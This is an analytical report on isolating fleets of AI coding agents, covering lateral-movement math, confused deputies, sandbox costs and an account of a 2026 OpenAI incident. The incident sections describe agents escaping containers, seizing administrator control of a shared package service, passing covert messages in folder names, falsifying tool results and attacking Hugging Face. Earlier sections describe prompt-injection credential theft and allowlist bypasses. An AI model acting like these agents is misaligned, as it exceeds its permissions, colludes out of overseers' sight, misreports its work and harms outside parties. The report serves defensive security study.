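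Credentials often link hosts that have no other connection. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) describes "identity snowball" attacks, in which an intruder takes over one host and then uses the privileges of everyone logged in there to attack others. If twenty agents share a host, an attacker who escapes from one sandbox has the same opportunity, because the credentials of each of the other nineteen workloads may give access to additional systems.

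Chen, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement*, calculate this spread. They record which user accounts can access which hosts, then count the accounts that each pair of hosts shares. If two hosts share at least one account, a compromise of either can spread to the other. Starting from one compromised host, they repeat this step until it adds no new hosts, and call the fraction of hosts reached the attacker's reachability. If one maintenance account can access all fifty hosts in the example, reachability is 100% after a single step, whichever host is compromised first.

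Their remedy is to split accounts. In one of their illustrations, an attacker could use the account of a user named Charlie to reach a printer and, through it, a data server. Charlie creates a second account for the printer and removes the first account's access to it. He can still do everything he could before, but an attacker who steals the first account can no longer reach the data server through the printer. If the operator in the earlier example replaced the maintenance account with fifty accounts, each valid on one host, reachability through those accounts would fall to 2%.

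A plain graph doesn't distinguish an easy step from a nearly impossible one. Tyagi and Murugesan (2025), in *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation*, therefore give each service a "pivot potential" between 0 and 1, which represents how readily an attacker who reaches the service can continue from there. Remote login services get high values, while databases get low ones because a database connection seldom lets an attacker run commands on the machine. Tyagi and Murugesan multiply these values along each path and combine alternative routes with the formula for at least one success, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of success on the separate routes. They average the results over all pairs of starting points and targets to estimate the blast radius as a percentage of the network.

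The formula assumes that routes succeed or fail independently. Suppose ten routes lead to the results store and each has a 10% chance of working. Under the formula, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But if all ten routes depend on one stolen credential, they work or fail together, and the chance is 10%. Tyagi and Murugesan acknowledge that a single stolen credential can break the assumption, and suggest using the chance of the route most likely to work as a lower bound.

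Another weakness of their procedure is that each round counts earlier routes again, as though the attacker had made a new, independent attempt. A two-step route with a 10% chance rises to 19% in the next round, and after enough rounds the figure for everything reachable by such routes approaches 100%. The scores are therefore better suited to comparing two layouts with the same limit on steps than to predicting a loss. Tyagi and Murugesan, who work for the security company ColorTokens, found that removing the edges with high pivot potential lowered the scores most, but that result follows partly from the weights they chose.

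### Least privilege removes edges

By the mid-1970s, computer scientists had stated the principle of least privilege, that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. They justified it mainly as a way to limit damage from accidents and errors. On a graph, an unneeded privilege is an edge that the job never uses but an attacker might. The bug-fixing agent has to read one repository. If its token can also write to every other repository, the agent has an edge to each of them, and through them to any workload that later runs their code.

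A companion principle was to minimise the mechanisms that many users share and all depend on, because each one is a potential path between them. The package mirror, the results store and any credential broker that serves all thousand agents are such mechanisms. An operator can't delete them, because the agents need them to do their work.

Privileges can also outlast the need for them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers on the boundary between agents and the machines they run on. One of these papers presents PORTICO, a system that gives an agent a token for each subtask and revokes it when the subtask ends. If an agent needs write access to the results store only in the last minute of its run, an attacker who compromises it earlier can't use that access straight away, but can wait for it. The benefit is therefore greatest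 for privileges that the agent needs early and then never again.

### A thousand workloads in numbers

A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much group size can matter. Let N = 1,000 workloads run at once, each with a probability p = 0.001 of compromise, independently of the others. The operator has divided them into groups of size g, and one compromise exposes every workload in its group.

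A group stays safe only if every member does, which has probability (1 − p)^g. Each workload is therefore exposed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^g, and the expected number exposed is N(1 − (1 − p)^g). That number is 1 when every workload is separate (g = 1), about 95 with groups of 100, and about 632 when the whole cluster is one group.

When groups are small, the expected loss is roughly the group size multiplied by the expected number of compromises, which is 1 here. The expected loss grows more slowly for larger groups because two compromises sometimes fall in the same group, and the second exposes nothing new.

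The 63% chance of at least one compromise, worked out earlier, is the same in every arrangement because the boundaries in this calculation don't prevent the first compromise. They change only the size of the loss. With one large group, the operator loses everything 63% of the time and nothing otherwise. With separate workloads, the operator loses exactly one workload about 37% of the time and three or more only 8% of the time.

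Adding one shared service, such as the package mirror, can raise expected exposure from 1 workload to about 64, even when every workload is otherwise separate. This assumes that if any workload is compromised, the service is also compromised with probability q = 0.1, and that compromising the service exposes every workload. The probability that the service is compromised is then about 0.632 × 0.1, or 6.3%, which adds 63 workloads to the expected exposure. Direct compromises that don't spread to the service add another 0.9. The general formula for expected exposure is N[q(1 − (1 − p)^N) + (1 − q)(1 − (1 − p)^g)].

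| Workloads per group | Expected number exposed, no shared service | Expected number exposed, with the shared service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 64 |
| 20 (one host) | 20 | 81 |
| 100 | 95 | 149 |
| 1,000 (whole cluster) | 632 | 632 |

Complete separation reduces the expected loss by a factor of 632 without the service, but by a factor of about ten with it. An operator who has already separated the workloads would gain nothing by dividing them further, but a lot by strengthening the mirror. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 would reduce expected exposure to about 7, and lowering it to 0.001 would reduce exposure to under 2.

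The calculation uses the favorable assumption that the service faces a single 10% chance of being brought down, however many workloads are compromised. If each compromised workload had its own 10% chance of doing so, expected exposure with separate workloads would be about 96.

### Routes through a permitted service

The shared service can also give an attacker a transitive path out of the cluster. The agent's network rules may forbid all connections to the internet, but the package mirror has to contact public registries. If an attacker takes over the mirror, or finds a way to make it fetch any address, the ban no longer has much effect. OpenAI's agents took such a path in 2026 through a package service they were allowed to use.

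GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) attributes the oversight to how operators usually write allowlists. They consider what data might leave through each approved destination, but pay less attention to what that destination can contact. GitLab advises treating any internal service that an untrusted workload can reach as though it faced the internet.

An agent with a short allowlist may still be able to reach many systems indirectly. Suppose it may contact four services, each of those may contact ten others, and each of those may contact ten more. If none of these sets overlap, the agent is within two steps of 44 systems and within three steps of 444. An attacker will never get to use most of those connections, because that would require taking over or misusing a system at every step. But an operator who reviews only the agent's own allowlist has checked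 just four of the 444 systems that an attack could reach, or less than 1%.

The operator can often cut such a path at its second step. GitLab recommends limiting the proxy's outgoing connections to the registries it serves, and blocking administrative functions that clients don't need for downloading packages. With the first restriction, an attacker who controls the mirror can still contact those registries, but not arbitrary servers.

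Some transitive paths don't involve a network connection from the agent. Suppose the agent writes a hostile patch to the results store, and a build server later collects it and runs it. The agent has never contacted the build server, and a perfect set of network rules for its sandbox would show no route to it. The same is true when one agent leaves a note in shared memory and another later reads it as an instruction. To find these paths, an operator has to trace where data goes and which programs act on it.

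### The confused deputy

An attacker may not even need to take over the service in the middle. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there could save debugging output in a file that the user named. The company had also given it permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep statistics there, and that directory contained the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the records.

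The compiler was the confused deputy because it had authority from both the user and the company, and no way to specify which to use for a given file. Hardy points out that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone later gave the compiler the extra permission. On a graph, that change added an edge from every user of the compiler to every file in its directory, though no user's permissions had changed.

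The obvious repairs didn't work well. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to its own directory, but some users might legitimately need to put a file there. It could keep a list of sensitive files, but someone would have to update the list whenever the directory changed. Tymshare's programmers added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

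Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and gives permission to use it. The user would hand the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use only that capability to write the output. A user with no right to change the billing file would have no capability for it to hand over. Hardy worked for Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system was built on capabilities, so he was also arguing for his employer's product. Later theory supports the distinction he drew, however. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, proves that access control systems and object capability systems are fundamentally different, and formally defines what it means for a program to be free from confused deputy attacks.

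In a cluster of agents, many services can become confused deputies. For example, the package mirror uses its own internet access to fetch files for agents, and a tool server uses its own password to restart programs for them. Workload identity lets these services identify the agent making a request, but the next system receives only the mirror's or tool server's identity, and may allow a request that it would have refused from the agent. These services therefore have to check what the agent is allowed to do before acting, or use a narrow token from the agent instead of their own credentials, which is closer to Hardy's solution.

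An agent becomes a confused deputy when prompt injection leads it to use its own access on an attacker's behalf. With several agents, the attack can pass from one to another, because an agent with few privileges can ask one with more to act for it. Rashidi describes SEAgent, a system that treats this escalation as a confused deputy problem and tracks agents' interactions with one another and with tools in an information flow graph.

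### When copies fail together

The case for small groups is strongest when compromises are independent, but they probably aren't independent for copies of one model. At the opposite extreme, suppose all thousand agents are compromised together or not at all, with the same probability of 0.001. Expected exposure is then 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 at every group size.

That average is misleading on its own, because in 999 cases out of 1,000 nothing happens, and in the remaining case every agent is compromised at once. Separating the agents doesn't help, because the compromise doesn't have to spread. The expected loss for the undivided cluster drops from 632 to 1, because there are no longer a thousand separate chances of a first compromise.

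Real fleets will usually be somewhere in between. Suppose half of each agent's risk comes from a common cause that affects every copy, and half is independent. Expected exposure is about 394 for one large group and still 1 for separate workloads, so separation still helps a lot on average. But at every group size, there is still a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing the entire fleet at once.

Hostile text can mislead many copies of a model at once, but the copies could also fail together for other reasons. An operator will often give them the same standing instructions, tools and software image, and a flaw in the sandbox exists in all thousand sandboxes. Differences between the agents' tasks and outputs should prevent some joint failures, but this reasoning doesn't show how many.

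Agents that share discoveries can also fail together, even if they start out independent. Suppose each of the thousand agents has a 0.001 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. If they can't communicate, the expected number of escapes is 1. If they can, and every agent uses whatever method one of them finds, there is a 63% chance that all of them escape. The expected number is then 632, the same as for a cluster with no internal boundaries. In GitLab's account of the OpenAI incident, the agents explored as a group the one service they could reach, then shared the method that worked.

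A compromise can spread through a message that tells other agents how to break out, because each agent that receives it can then break its own boundary. An operator who maps only which systems can control which others would miss this. Any shared place where agents can both write and read can carry such a message, even if it wasn't meant for communication. Removing these places matters most when the sandboxes are identical.

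Limiting each agent's outside access to what it needs (least privilege) still reduces the damage when every copy fails, whereas boundaries between the copies may not. If each agent's token covers only one repository, a thousand compromised agents can reach at most a thousand repositories, and none can reach the customer database. An attacker would need to compromise only one agent to reach everything if each token covered everything.

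### Unknown probabilities and missing edges

None of the probabilities in the example was measured, and the results are sensitive to them. If p were 0.01 instead of 0.001, groups of 100 would have an expected exposure of 634, about the same as the undivided cluster had before. Rashidi reports that a study in the review found agents taking benign but out-of-scope actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting. Such actions are usually much less serious than a hostile takeover, so the figure doesn't estimate p. But it suggests that an operator who also counts straying agents as compromised shouldn't assume a rate of 0.001.

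A graph also contains only the edges that someone thought to include. OpenAI's package service was on an approved list, but defenders did not yet know about the flaws that turned it into a way out. A calculated blast radius can therefore be too small. It can also be too large if it includes edges that exist in principle but that no attacker would manage to use.

The example also assumes that a boundary around one workload always holds. If each compromised workload instead has a 1% chance of breaking out and exposing the whole cluster, expected exposure with separate workloads rises from 1 to about 11, and most of it comes from the rare escapes.

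Rashidi found little evidence for comparing the strength of different boundaries. Researchers test isolation designs and capability systems against attackers but almost never compare them on a shared benchmark. One study in the review tested 1,709 real denylists (lists of commands an agent may not run) and found that 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. A denylist is a much weaker control than a microVM, so these rates don't apply to sandboxes in general. They do show that an attacker can get past a control even when it is in place and the operator's graph shows no edge there.

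## Controlled measurements of the cost and strength of isolation

The overhead of isolation is easier to measure than its strength. Researchers can time how long a sandbox takes to start, but a sandbox that nobody has escaped may still have a flaw. Measurements from 2026 suggest that a separate sandbox adds little to most agents' running time, because agents spend far longer waiting for the model. There is much less evidence about how well sandboxes contain agents.

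### Start-up time

Start-up time matters more when the operator creates sandboxes often. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) present a tool that confines each command an agent runs while using the host's kernel. They timed a command that only prints text, on a computer with a Ryzen 5 laptop processor and 8 GB of memory. The median of 20 runs was about 6 ms with Sandlock, including about 5 ms added by the sandbox. Docker, the widely used container software, took roughly 260 ms, about 44 times as long.

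Agents may run dozens of short commands a minute. At 30 a minute, a new Docker container for each command would add nearly 8 seconds of waiting to every minute of work. But in the example of the thousand bug-fixing agents, each attempt needs only one sandbox, so the 260 ms delay occurs only once per attempt.

*Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system that gives every agent job its own microVM, puts microVM boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. That figure comes from the 2020 paper that introduced Firecracker, the microVM software the system uses. At 300 ms each, starting twenty microVMs one after another on a host would take 6 seconds.

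Preparing the software inside a sandbox can take longer than starting the sandbox. *Readie* (2026) tests a system that restores saved environments instead of setting them up from scratch. Its developers recorded the code that an agent using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 model ran on 1,084 data analysis tasks, then replayed it in Readie and in the benchmarks' own sandboxes. Readie cut total initialisation time from 1.23 hours to 0.14, or from about 4 seconds per task to half a second. Total time fell from 4.40 hours to 3.35. These totals probably exclude time spent waiting for the model to respond, so the saving would be a smaller share of a real run.

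Developers who train coding agents need many sandboxes, which gives them a reason to choose lighter isolation. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) replaces containers with a restricted view of the file system and reports preparation times at 25% of a container baseline. Part of that speedup comes from reusing cached software, which an operator could also do with stronger isolation.

### Memory, files and network traffic

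*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports that an agent container uses about 50 MB of memory when idle and 200 MB at its peak. The thousand agents in the example would therefore need about 200 GB, or 4 GB per host, if they all peaked together. A microVM needs more memory because it also runs its own kernel and system services.

Abdollahi and colleagues provide the most detailed timings on agent tasks, though for an unusually strong design, Airlock, which uses two virtual machines per agent. It raised the average time of a local tool call by 23%, from 1.04 to 1.28 seconds. Calls in disk-heavy tasks were no slower, but those in network-heavy tasks took 39% longer. Total running time rose by only 7% because model calls made up over 70% of it. That figure is consistent with a 23% slowdown in local work, if local work makes up the other 30%.

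Which sandbox is faster can depend on the task. Wang and Zheng also ran Redis, an in-memory database, and found that Sandlock handled as many requests as an unconfined process, while Docker handled about 76% as many. But when two programs exchanged short messages, each round trip took 19 microseconds both in Docker and without a sandbox, compared with 55 microseconds in Sandlock when its supervisor had to check each message.

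*Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026) recommends benchmarks with identical hardware, equal processor and memory limits, and recorded software versions. The 2026 figures for agents come from different machines and tasks, so the difference between two of them doesn't measure the overhead of a microVM.

Prasakis measured ease of use by comparing SideKernel, his microVM sandbox for Macs, with similar products in 23 yes-or-no tests, such as whether file changes sync both ways between the sandbox and the host. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes scored highest. Prasakis wrote the tests and scored his own product, although he fixed the pass criteria in advance. The tests show which features each product has but don't measure delay or resistance to attack.

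### The healthcare figures are probably estimates

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company and states that gVisor adds 2 to 5 ms to opening a network connection and makes sequential file reads 20 to 40% slower. Maiti considers both slowdowns acceptable because the model takes 500 to 3,000 ms to respond.

Maiti gives no hardware, baseline, test program or number of runs for these figures. It is also doubtful from his account that the fleet had run under gVisor at all. None of its three generations of virtual machine image, dated 3 February to 9 March 2026, included gVisor, which Maiti lists as part of the "current migration target". The figures may come from a trial or from general knowledge of gVisor, but they are not documented measurements of the deployment.

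They are still plausible, and his argument about connection delay would hold even if they were far off, because even 50 ms is small next to a model response. Slow file reads may not matter to an agent that mostly calls online services, but his argument about files is weaker for coding agents, which may read thousands of files between model calls as they build and test software.

| What it measures | Mechanism | Figure | Source | Basis |
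|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Docker container | About 260 ms | Wang and Zheng | Median of 20 runs |
| Start-up | gVisor | About 200 ms | Wang and Zheng | Listed for comparison; no test described |
| Start-up | Firecracker microVM | About 100 ms | Wang and Zheng | Listed for comparison; no test described |
| Memory | Container | 50 MB idle, 200 MB peak | *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* | Agent sandboxes |
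| New connection | gVisor | 2–5 ms added | Maiti | No method given |
| Sequential reads | gVisor | 20–40% slower | Maiti | No method given |
| Local tool call | Two virtual machines per agent | 23% slower | Abdollahi and colleagues | Agent tasks on a development board |

### Costs that benchmarks miss

These tests used jobs that fit on one machine. Training a large model can occupy hundreds of machines, which exchange results at every step and wait for the slowest. The extra 35 microseconds per message in the Sandlock test is negligible for an agent that calls a model over the internet. But 10,000 such messages in sequence would add 0.35 seconds, and a training job might incur that delay at every step. Some training networks also let one machine write directly into another's memory without involving the operating system, so that traffic would bypass a filter in the operating system.

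An operator can often avoid this conflict by separating the two kinds of work. The machines that update the model can share a fast network inside one tight boundary, while the agents' code runs in sandboxes elsewhere. The training machines still trust one another, so the operator has to keep agent-written code off them.

That is harder when the agent's task is to write code for GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes how the AI developer DeepSeek matches sandboxes to tasks during training. Security-sensitive tasks can run in microVMs, but short jobs, including GPU code, run in containers that DeepSeek creates in advance and reuses. This saves set-up time, but the jobs don't get the clean start that a new sandbox provides.

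Virtual machines can also make a product less reliable. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work that originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. If the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't respond or help to fix the fault. Anthropic moved the loop that calls the model out of the virtual machine and left code execution inside, which it says had little effect on security. It also moved local tool servers out, partly because some had to work with programs on the host. The agent can call these servers from inside the virtual machine, so they are a possible route to the host and their permissions now matter more.

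Isolation can also interfere with security monitoring. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors programs and files on employees' computers for signs of an attack. Corporate security teams asked Anthropic why this software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork. The virtual machine that confined Claude also blocked the software, which could detect only one opaque process. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't live monitoring. The virtual machine limits how much of the computer an intruder inside it can reach, but the intruder may go unnoticed for longer.

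Isolation can also save users work, a benefit that timing tests don't measure. When Anthropic added an operating system sandbox to Claude Code, its coding agent, the number of permission requests to users fell by 84%. Users had been approving about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as they received more of them.

### Credentials sent out in 24 of 25 attempts

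An exercise that Anthropic ran in February 2026 provides the clearest measurement of what happens without a boundary. One of its researchers, playing the attacker, emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine instructions, but one step told Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran it, and the team then repeated the prompt 25 times. Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of those runs.

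This is far worse than Claude's results against hostile text in general. On a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. Claude's defences against these attacks depend heavily on what the user wants. In the exercise, the instruction came from the user, so the model had no sign that anything was wrong. Anthropic says a human contractor given those instructions would have done the same.

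All 24 successes came from one prompt, so they don't show that 96% of such attacks work. Even for that prompt, 25 independent trials would be compatible with a true rate from about 80% to nearly 100%. But an operator can conclude without an exact rate that a model can't be the only protection for a secret it can read.

Anthropic concludes that only limits in the environment would have worked, namely a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of Claude's reach and egress rules that block the upload. This conclusion follows from how the controls work, but Anthropic doesn't report rerunning the prompt with them on.

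Keeping a secret out of the sandbox is a stronger limit than an egress rule, which has to block every way of sending data out. An outside researcher showed how such a rule can fail in Cowork, which had to be able to contact Anthropic's own service. A hostile file in the user's workspace led Claude to upload other workspace files to an attacker's account on that service. The proxy allowed the upload because the service was on the allowlist. Cowork's credentials were safe on the host, but the user's files had to be in the sandbox for Claude to work on them.

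Anthropic now runs a second check that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, which stops uploads to other accounts. But this check runs inside the virtual machine, so an attacker with full control of that machine might be able to bypass it.

### Evidence on escapes

The credential exercise involved no escape, because Claude used access it already had. On escapes, Rashidi reports that in one benchmark, capable models could find and exploit known weaknesses that the designers had deliberately left in containers. This shows that badly configured or unpatched containers are unsafe for containing such models. It doesn't show how likely escape is from a well-maintained container, or how containers compare with gVisor or microVMs.

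Field experience also suggests that misconfiguration is a source of failure. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic reviewed recent internal evaluations and found several misconfigurations that models had exploited, but no model that had broken through its sandbox boundary to reach unauthorised outside resources. Anthropic also says that, across its products, established components such as gVisor and the hypervisor held up, while the allowlist proxy it built itself failed. Attackers have had years to test the established components. These are a company's reports about its own systems, and a review can miss an escape that left no trace.

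Some claims of protection are not based on tests with real attacks. Maiti says that his design directly mitigates nine of eleven attack patterns that other researchers had demonstrated on agents. He reached that number by matching each pattern to a control that should stop it, and does not report repeating the attacks against the finished design.

### A score from 0 to 4

Operators comparing sandbox products have few independent tests to consult. Willison (2026) complains that the products are rarely documented thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by the developer georgebuilds, proposes a common scale and scores 26 products on seven layers: separation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and logging.

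Each layer gets a strength score:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces the limit |
| 1 | The confined program can ignore or bypass the limit |
| 2 | Separate software enforces it, and the operator can change it |
| 3 | The operating system's kernel enforces it and nobody can loosen it during the session |
| 4 | The resource is absent from the sandbox, or hardware separates it |

The scoring guide *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* rates separation from the host at 2 for an ordinary container, 3 for gVisor and 4 for a microVM. A second score, from 0 to 3, records how finely the operator can adjust each limit.

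Scoring each layer separately shows where a "sandboxed" product is weak. E2B, a cloud service that runs agents in microVMs, scores 4 for separation from the host but only 1 for credentials, because it passes secrets to the agent in readable form. The taxonomy suggests combining products and taking the higher score at each layer, which assumes that the products still work properly together.

Nobody appears to have validated the scores as a whole. The author marks version 1.0 as pending community review, and according to the scoring guide, scores based on documents and source code are preliminary and no substitute for a security audit. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, praises the scheme but notes that nearly all the scores came from documentation. The project includes a program that checks a running sandbox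 against its claimed scores. The chief executive had not yet used it, and such tests would confirm that a control is active but not measure how hard it is to break.

The scale also ranks types of mechanism, not particular products, so a microVM scores 4 whether its software is carefully maintained or full of flaws. The scores give only an order, so a 4 doesn't mean twice the strength of a 2. Even the order is open to dispute. For example, the guide ranks microVMs above macOS's Seatbelt, which Prasakis declined to do.

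According to TechRadar, the taxonomy counts data theft as addressed when the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. Before its leak was fixed, Cowork exposed only the user's chosen folder, sent traffic through a proxy with an allowlist and kept credentials on the host. Based on Anthropic's description, it would probably have met that standard, even though an attacker could still have taken the user's files.

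### Unknown vulnerabilities

Wang and Zheng ran ten checks on the Sandlock sandbox, such as trying to read a forbidden file or contact a forbidden host, and it behaved correctly in all of them. Such tests can only cover attacks that someone has thought to try. Wang and Zheng also assume that the host's kernel has no exploitable flaws, which the checks can't confirm, and they recommend a microVM when hostile customers share a machine.

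More tests would help only up to a point. If 1,000 independent attempts at one kind of attack all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a thousand agents making one attempt each would produce about three escapes. The calculation also assumes that future attacks resemble the ones in the test. An attack that exploits a new flaw in the virtualisation layer may work nearly every time.

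New flaws turn up in products that people already use. Rashidi describes the 2026 Pwn2Own contest in Berlin, which pays researchers for working attacks on current software and that year added a category for coding agents. Entries had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use, so persuading the model to produce forbidden text didn't count. Contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three target agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, although the vendors already knew about some of them. The attacks don't show how often gVisor or a microVM would fail, because they targeted the agent products, but they succeeded against products that had passed whatever tests their developers ran before release.

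## Incident evidence: OpenAI's research environment, May to July 2026

Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing crossed several boundaries in its research environment. In July some of them used the internet access they had gained to break into systems at Hugging Face. No outside attacker directed them. OpenAI published its account, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on 26 August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* appeared the same day. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, did the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

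Nobody ran the agents from this incident in a second environment with different boundaries, so any claim about what another design would have prevented is an inference. But the agents looked for weaknesses over many weeks, far more persistently than the scripted checks in the previous section, and the record shows in some detail which boundaries they got through.

### A container for each run, one package service for many

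OpenAI gave each training or evaluation run its own container, with tools such as a command line, Python and a browser. It controlled the network boundary separately from the container. Some workloads had no internet access, while others could read web pages through WebCache, an internal service that applied central rules to what it fetched.

The workloads involved in the July attack had no direct internet access. They installed software through Artifactory, JFrog's package repository, which OpenAI hosted on its own machines so that agents could get packages without contacting public registries themselves. Artifactory kept copies of packages and fetched missing ones from those registries, much like the package mirror in the example of the thousand bug-fixing agents.

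Many of these workloads logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, which showed that a request came from a research workload but not which one. METR adds that Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate, so agents could see which packages other agents had requested.

OpenAI's design therefore combined both kinds of boundary. Each container enclosed a single run, making it a workload-level boundary for execution. A large group of runs shared a credential, and Artifactory treated them all alike.

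Several of the events below involved ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a given flaw in a target program and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI ran it without the filters that stop its public products from helping with cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. Many of the 898 tasks appear to be impossible, since OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved. Some agents had budgets that let them run for days, so an agent stuck on a task could try each of the few things it could reach, including Artifactory.

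### May: messages between runs, then the internet

The boundary between separate runs failed first. On 12 May an agent in a training run couldn't download a protein database file it needed, so it left a note on Artifactory asking any agent that had the file to upload it. The next day other agents found notes like this and started adding their own. The collection grew into what OpenAI calls a message board.

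The agents wrote files that other runs could read, using the shared credential OpenAI had given them to install packages. No software flaw was involved. The containers could not connect to one another directly, but they could all connect to the same storage. Even a perfect sandbox around each agent would not have prevented the file sharing, because no agent left its sandbox.

On 26 May, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the message board. Artifactory acted as a confused deputy by using its own internet access on behalf of agents that had none. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), two OpenAI researchers told the Black Hat security conference that an internal research model had found the flaw. The same model later carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

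Agents in an unrelated workload found another indirect route on the same day. They were allowed to use WebCache, and through it they set up a relay on Hugging Face's public hosting service, using login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. The relay could then contact other sites for them. WebCache could apply any destination rules it had only to the relay's address, not to the sites the relay contacted. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack.

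Around this time an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI took Artifactory offline on 5 July, 40 days after the first internet access.

### June: administrator control and an alert

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation used a different flaw to turn the shared credential into an administrator credential. They then created new administrator accounts and, over the following days, installed extensions that let them run commands inside Artifactory. As administrators, they could change software that other workloads install, and their accounts would still exist after the operator deleted their sandboxes.

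On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network and raised an alert. The responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and established that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the evaluation did not need to stop, and it continued.

The agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it crash late on 4 July. While restoring it, responders found the unauthorised accounts and extensions, and OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, eight days after the alert. The crash, rather than the alert, led to a full response.

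OpenAI brought a rebuilt Artifactory online early on 6 July. New workloads no longer received the shared credential, and OpenAI had blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. OpenAI let cyber evaluations resume on 7 July. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realize that the message board existed or understand what the communication between agents meant. Their repairs dealt with the flaw and the credential they knew about, but many runs could still write to the same service, and the service could still contact the internet.

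SC Media (2026), reporting on the Black Hat talk, described a separate, similar incident at OpenAI days before the attack on Hugging Face. The agents used different flaws in the two incidents, but on the same service and for the same purposes, so an operator comparing designs should probably treat the incidents as one failure with a break of about three days, from the crash late on 4 July to the early hours of 8 July.

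### July: out again after the rebuild

On 6 July, agents tried three times to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service and failed. An attempt succeeded shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuild. That afternoon, agents began leaving messages again, this time in folder names instead of files. METR explains that this required only the minimal permissions an agent needs to install packages.

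Removing the shared credential had not given each run its own identity. OpenAI's timeline records anonymous requests to the new service on 8 July and anonymous access tokens on 9 July, so the service appears to have accepted at least some requests without a credential. Any workload that could connect to the service could make such requests. Access to those functions therefore depended on network location, and in this respect the repair may have moved the service further from workload-level isolation.

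On 9 July an ExploitGym agent obtained root (full administrator control) in the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. Later that night another agent independently did the same. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet from the virtual machine, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection. The agent got out through Artifactory instead.

The same agent tried two routes with the same privileges, which is the closest the incident comes to a controlled comparison. Control of the virtual machine didn't help it on the direct route, which suggests that OpenAI enforced the outbound rules somewhere the agent couldn't change them. The rules had no effect on the indirect route, because Artifactory made the connection to the outside.

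OpenAI names two agents that got root this way. METR's evidence suggests that many more left their containers. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined contain falsified tool results, in which the record shows an output that the listed command didn't produce. METR says agents had to escape the container into the surrounding virtual machine before they could work on this technique. It expects its count is too low because the classifier missed some cases.

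Neither organisation reports that an agent escaped from a virtual machine to its host. The evidence from July is therefore about containers. It doesn't show how well microVMs would have contained these agents, and OpenAI didn't require microVMs for all workloads in this environment until 20 July.

From 9 July, agents also replaced a trusted software image in Artifactory's cache with one they controlled. Any workload that requested the trusted image could then have received and run the replacement. The agent responsible was trying to take over the target program in its own task, not other agents' sandboxes, and OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the replacement. If one had, the agents would have controlled code in another sandbox without connecting to it.

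### Twelve hundred agents on one message board

By 8 July, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, all meant to work in isolation. According to METR, by the end of 13 July about 1,200 of them had used the new message board and sent one another over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

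Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board, not counting files. Agents shared stolen credentials, working methods and tools, and some assigned jobs to others. One posted code for getting out of the container, along with an account of how it had done so.

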